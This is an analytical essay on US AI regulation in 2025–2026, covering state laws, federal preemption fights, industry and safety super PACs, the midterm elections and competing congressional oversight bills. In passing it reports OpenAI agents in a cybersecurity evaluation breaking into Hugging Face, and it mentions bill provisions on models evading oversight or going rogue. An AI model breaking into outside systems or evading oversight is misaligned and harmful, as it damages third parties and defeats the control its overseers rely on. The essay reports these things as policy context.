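The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. The department was the only agency to meet the order's 11 March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Commerce's delay weakened the rest of the plan, because the broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws Commerce has listed, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes that list.

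The first court fight began on 9 April, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its algorithmic discrimination law. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The task force's role was still unclear. The department did not immediately answer when Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) asked whether the case was part of the work the order had started.

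Colorado's law covered AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to disclose information and take steps to prevent discrimination. The Justice Department objected that the law made an exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the department's claim as one of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment. This claim differed from the interstate commerce argument that had drawn much of the attention in November, and it would be hard to use against a law like SB 53.

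On 27 April a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties under Colorado's AI law until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law before it took effect on 30 June. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that they did so with SB 189. This replaced the only state law named in the administration's order, so the administration did not have to defeat that law in court.

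It is unclear how much the lawsuit mattered. Colorado's governor had been sympathetic to a federal moratorium in 2025, which suggests that the law already had powerful doubters in the state. Still, Colorado, which is run by Democrats, did not simply ignore Washington, although Hashim had predicted that such states would. His prediction fits New York better.

### New York copies California

On the day Trump signed his order, Transformer published an exclusive by the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky about a Democratic governor weakening an AI bill. *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* reported that Gov. Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's AI law, citing two unnamed people who had seen the edits. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same thing that day from its own sources.

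Lapowsky's article compared the two texts clause by clause. RAISE covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. The main duties in Hochul's version, which used the SB 53 text, applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue would have escaped them. RAISE also banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's version required developers to publish their safety test results but let them release a model that had failed the tests. It capped fines at $1 million, while RAISE allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

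The explanation for Hochul's decision was weaker. One source had a "gut reaction" that Leading the Future had frightened her with an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and Bores had just held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky also reported that New York's technology lobby preferred some of RAISE's wording, so Hochul was not simply doing what local companies had asked.

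A source described Hochul's message to legislators as "Take it or leave it". But legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the bill on 19 December, according to City & State New York (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the final terms kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, created a state office to monitor AI, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. In March 2026, Hochul signed the amendments that put the deal into law, with enforcement to start in January 2027 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*).

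The similarity between the two laws may matter more to the federal debate than the clauses New York's law lost. The case for preemption depends on states having different rules, but two of the largest states now had roughly the same rules on frontier AI. Lapowsky noted that some people were already suggesting SB 53 as the basis for a national standard.

### The American Resolve investigation

In December and January, Transformer also looked into the people campaigning against state laws. *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy...*, published on 29 January 2026, was the main result. Leamer had long commented on technology policy as head of the Digital First Project, which described itself as a non-profit, but Hashim found that it was not a separate legal entity. Leamer told him that it was a project within American Resolve, another non-profit. A vice-president of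 the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory had set up American Resolve in 2022, when Leamer also worked at Targeted Victory.

Tax filings showed that American Resolve paid Targeted Victory about $200,000 of the $266,000 it spent in 2022 and $344,000 of the $399,000 it spent in 2023. Its 2024 filing included no breakdown. The donors were undisclosed, and Leamer did not provide a list. Hashim also noted that Digital First had run advertisements against TikTok in early 2023, a year after The Washington Post reported that Meta was paying Targeted Victory to turn the public against the app.

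The filings are strong evidence that American Resolve and the consultancy were closely tied, but weaker evidence that the consultancy kept the money, because payments for "media consulting placement" can include the cost of the ads themselves. The filings also end before the preemption fight began, so they don't show who paid for the later campaign, including the $10 million in advertising for preemption that Leamer oversaw at Build American AI. The article is best read as a reason for caution about treating Leamer as an independent expert.

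Leamer replied, without disputing the figures, that Transformer's own funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed the reply in full and linked to its list of donors. Leamer's point about Transformer's interests was fair, since Transformer was investigating the opponents of groups that share its main funder.

### Whether to make a deal

While these campaigns continued, people who wanted rules for frontier AI debated whether to offer the other side a deal. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, writers on AI policy, thought they should do so quickly. As Hashim summarised their case, public interest in AI would grow, and worries about children and jobs would then crowd out worries about catastrophe. Industry super PACs would also make legislators more cautious. Safety advocates would therefore never have a better chance to make a deal, and should accept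 broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning their allies in the wider campaign.

Hashim replied in *A deal not worth making*, Transformer's issue of 17 October 2025, that the plan was "a terrible idea". He thought the super PAC threat was exaggerated, because there was little evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's equivalent had swung elections. He also doubted that the deal could pass, because it would need 60 senators, Democrats would demand exemptions beyond child safety, and each added exemption would lose Republican votes. He warned that if safety groups betrayed their existing partners, they would struggle to find new ones.

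He proposed a smaller deal. Congress would require transparency from frontier developers, establish CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing center) in law, and perhaps create a testing regime. In return, it would override state laws on those subjects only. Child-safety campaigners and artists would lose nothing, so the coalition could survive.

Both sides expected concerns about frontier AI to lose prominence. Ball and Leicht concluded that safety advocates should make a deal early, while Hashim concluded that they would need allies later. Hashim's argument about Senate votes was stronger, as the NDAA attempt soon showed. But he didn't name anyone who would vote for his own deal, which he said "could actually pass". It would have left laws like Colorado's in place, so it offered little to the many companies that use AI without developing frontier models. Safety groups would also have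 lost SB 53, which was less than three weeks old.

Supporters of preemption moved closer to offering a trade. In December, Andreessen Horowitz published nine pillars for federal legislation. Hashim liked the proposal for government testing of dangerous capabilities but mocked a proposed transparency standard under which developers would disclose which languages a model supported. Obernolte said that states could still regulate how people use AI while federal law governed its development. The White House released its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, and by May Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws.

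On 27 May the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker confirmed that he would sign it. The bill imposes transparency duties like those in California and New York, and also requires outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies. Two days later Hashim wrote in Transformer that Obernolte's offer now looked "untenable", because safety advocates would expect any federal deal to include audits. He thought that opponents of regulation, by blocking federal rules for a year, had lost the best terms they were likely to get. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed all three state measures, told him that strong state laws improved safety advocates' negotiating position.

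That is true as long as the Senate needs 60 votes. A party that could pass preemption alone could override a strict state law as easily as a weak one. Illinois is also a less dramatic example than Hashim suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, and he conceded that it was not especially burdensome, so adding audits to a federal bill might not burden the leading developers much. Even so, seven months after Ball and Leicht urged a quick deal, the safety groups' position had improved. The midterm elections, which would test the super PAC threat, were still more than five months away.

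## June to December 2026: federal oversight bills and the midterm elections

On 4 June 2026, six days after Hashim called Obernolte's terms "untenable", Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with better terms. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

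Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a document from Trahan's office that named some of the laws the draft would affect. California would lose its training-data disclosure law and part of a law on watermarking AI content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning Congress would set the standards and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

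### What the sponsors offered in return

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that these developers would have to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

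This was close to the narrow trade Hashim had proposed in October 2025, plus the audits he said in May that safety groups would now expect. The groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill was too weak to justify overriding the states. The sunset clause only partly answered Carson's objection, because the preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, but AI could change a lot in that time.

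The House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, and its sponsors said it would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

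Licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, would carry out the assessments. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) explains that they would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Their reports to the government would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. The federal regulator would therefore be almost the only check on a careless organization.

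Safety groups reacted differently. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) mentions endorsements from a "broad coalition" of them, while ARI gave its view in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

When Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. By November he expected Congress to go further than FRONTIER. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats saw the bill's preemption as a nonstarter and that party leaders resented Trahan for going over their heads.

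### Control without a licence

While Congress argued, the administration began to influence which models companies could release. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government examination of certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), and the administration still holds that position.

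Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described both events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Tech Policy Press reported that Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

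In Transformer's 4 December issue, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. The comparison is accurate in practice, because a developer may legally release a model without asking but now knows that Commerce can take it off the market afterwards, so it has every reason to ask first. The comparison is less accurate legally, because a licensing statute would normally give a company published criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal. LawAI complained that in June the government had improvised with powers never designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process, which would be a serious problem even if the decision was right.

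Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill depends on the same view, that the government already has the power to stop a dangerous release. He said the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop one "than it is today".

Pressure for a statute grew after July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties, led by Trahan and Beyer, cited the attack and asked their leaders to move legislation urgently. The same day, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and states to keep the right to go further. They dismissed voluntary commitments as reaching "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

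The White House still chose voluntary commitments. Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Transformer reported in short news items that the White House then unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting (*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026)).

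In December, Trump's AI task force gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until the 31st to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know everything the auditors will check. The administration, though hostile to state AI laws, was now asking for outside audits, which Illinois had introduced in May.

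### The super PACs and the midterms

Leading the Future was meant to make politicians afraid to vote for rules like these. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. Transformer's issue of 16 October reported that it had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Hashim and Irwin wrote that Transformer's reporting had reportedly contributed to that backlash. If so, it is one of the few documented effects of Transformer's work, though it affected a donor rather than an official.

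By then the network had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million left. Together, those sums are only about half of the launch figure, and the article doesn't explain the gap. Brockman's withdrawal accounts for some of it, and some donors may have promised money they never paid. The largest single effort was $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who lost to Micah Lasher. Hashim thought this was hardly a win, because Lasher had since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. But a super PAC also spends to frighten other legislators, and Bores's defeat could do that whatever Lasher believes.

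Hashim also concluded that the safety side was willing to outspend Leading the Future. The article lists $1.2 million from Guardrails Alliance, $4 million from Tomorrow Together and $3 million from Public First, which Anthropic backs. Together these exceed the roughly $4.65 million that Leading the Future had disclosed for the previous month but are far below its total. The article gives no total for the safety groups.

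Two weeks later, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) examined how much any of this mattered to voters. Safety groups insisted that AI was influencing votes, and industry groups denied it. The article cited a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

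Hashim found better evidence of AI's influence in how campaigns behaved. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its "redbox" messaging, the public notes it uses to tell outside groups what to put in their advertisements. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. He concluded that AI played a small but meaningful role by adding to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

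That reading of the polls is careful, but it treats AI and data centres as one subject. In many of their messages, Democrats attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data centres. A voter angry about those tax breaks or an electricity bill may have no opinion on who should audit a frontier model or whether California's rules should remain in force.

### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a bill stronger than FRONTIER in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to set strict safety rules, require tests and government approval for the most capable models, and override fewer state laws. By his count that morning, Democrats might need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. He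 also thought members of both parties would be less afraid of Leading the Future, which had lost the one competitive race it entered, while safety PACs "won big".

Hashim's vote-counting is sound, as it was in his forecast about the defence bill. His point about the PACs is weaker, because he accepted that AI had not decided most votes, and in a landslide almost any group that backed Democrats would have a good record. Legislators may still draw the lesson he expects them to.

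Getting Trump's signature would be harder. Hashim thought that Trump might dismiss the advisers who had led the party to defeat, and that AI companies would soften their opposition because a Democrat might win the presidency in 2028. He admitted that nothing about Trump is certain, and he had misjudged Trump's next move on state AI laws a year earlier. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require far more than four Republican senators.

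Irwin was more doubtful about the Democrats themselves. In her lead for *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), published on 6 November, she argued that the party had won with a wide range of candidates and little consensus. A party insider told her, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Progressives around Bernie Sanders favored moratoriums and protections for workers. Business-friendly Democrats preferred milder versions, such as pacing AI development instead of banning the most advanced kinds. Others backed the safety groups' demands for independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

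She also described Democrats who wanted to start with easy measures, such as putting the disclosure rules of California and New York into federal law. These Democrats may matter most for preemption, because Republicans could accept a modest disclosure bill and would probably ask for an end to stronger state laws in return. Hashim's forecast depends on large majorities reducing the need for such a compromise, which they would do only if Democrats vote together.

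### Three bills without preemption

Democrats had begun writing alternatives to FRONTIER before the election. In October, Sen. Maria Cantwell, who had helped remove the moratorium in 2025 and was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published a framework that called for "constant oversight" of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. Guthrie, who had put the moratorium into the budget bill, partly endorsed FRONTIER and said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

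On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act the same day, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act's draft text followed on 2 December, and Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed a day later.

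The table follows the comparison that Hashim and colleagues published on 4 December. A dash marks a point that their comparison leaves out.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
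| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | — | No |
| Liability | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties | — | — |
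| Limits on the pace of development | Yes, through CAISI | No direct limits | No direct limits |
| Start date | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | — | — |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Hashim ranked SAFE first, mainly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much goes into developing them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". He read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models would develop their successors without people. Another reason was that SAFE is the only one of the three under which the government would test models itself, both before a company used them internally and before a public release. Its liability rules and binding standards also counted in its favor.

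Such limits need someone who can measure progress inside a company. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Irwin and colleagues reported that METR also said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An outside verifier could face the same problem, which is a good argument for placing government evaluators inside companies.

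METR's estimate also supports Hashim's main objection to SAFE, that most of it would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, shortly before the next presidential election. Some delay is defensible because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards that could survive a lawsuit. The emergency powers would cover part of the gap, but they are meant to stop a model that is already dangerous and would do little to slow development before that point.

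Supporters of preemption object to all three bills for the same reason Hashim welcomed them. The bills would add federal rules without removing any state ones, so a developer would have to satisfy a federal regulator as well as California, New York and Illinois. In October Adam Thierer of R Street said of Cantwell's framework that there would be "no compromise" unless she got serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models. Other critics want lighter duties. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and praised that bill for covering only a handful of companies.

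The change in sponsors suggests that these objections still matter. The July version of FRONTIER had preemption and three Republican sponsors. Obernolte, who led it, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim called the absence of preemption from all three bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". So far the shift is mostly among Democrats, and Maloy is the only Republican to have joined them.

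### Nvidia before Congress

Congressional investigations need neither Trump's signature nor 60 votes in the Senate, and they had already begun. In the first week of December, House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about any diversion, or that Megaspeed's owner, Alice Huang, might be an intelligence asset. He also said he had not told the government about his affair with her, an omission Hashim described as a seeming violation of his security clearance. Rep. Brian Mast, a Republican, accused him of "very willful blindness". Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned his earlier claim that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

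Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats took over in January. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. All three oversight bills would put their new regulator in his department, and SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release.
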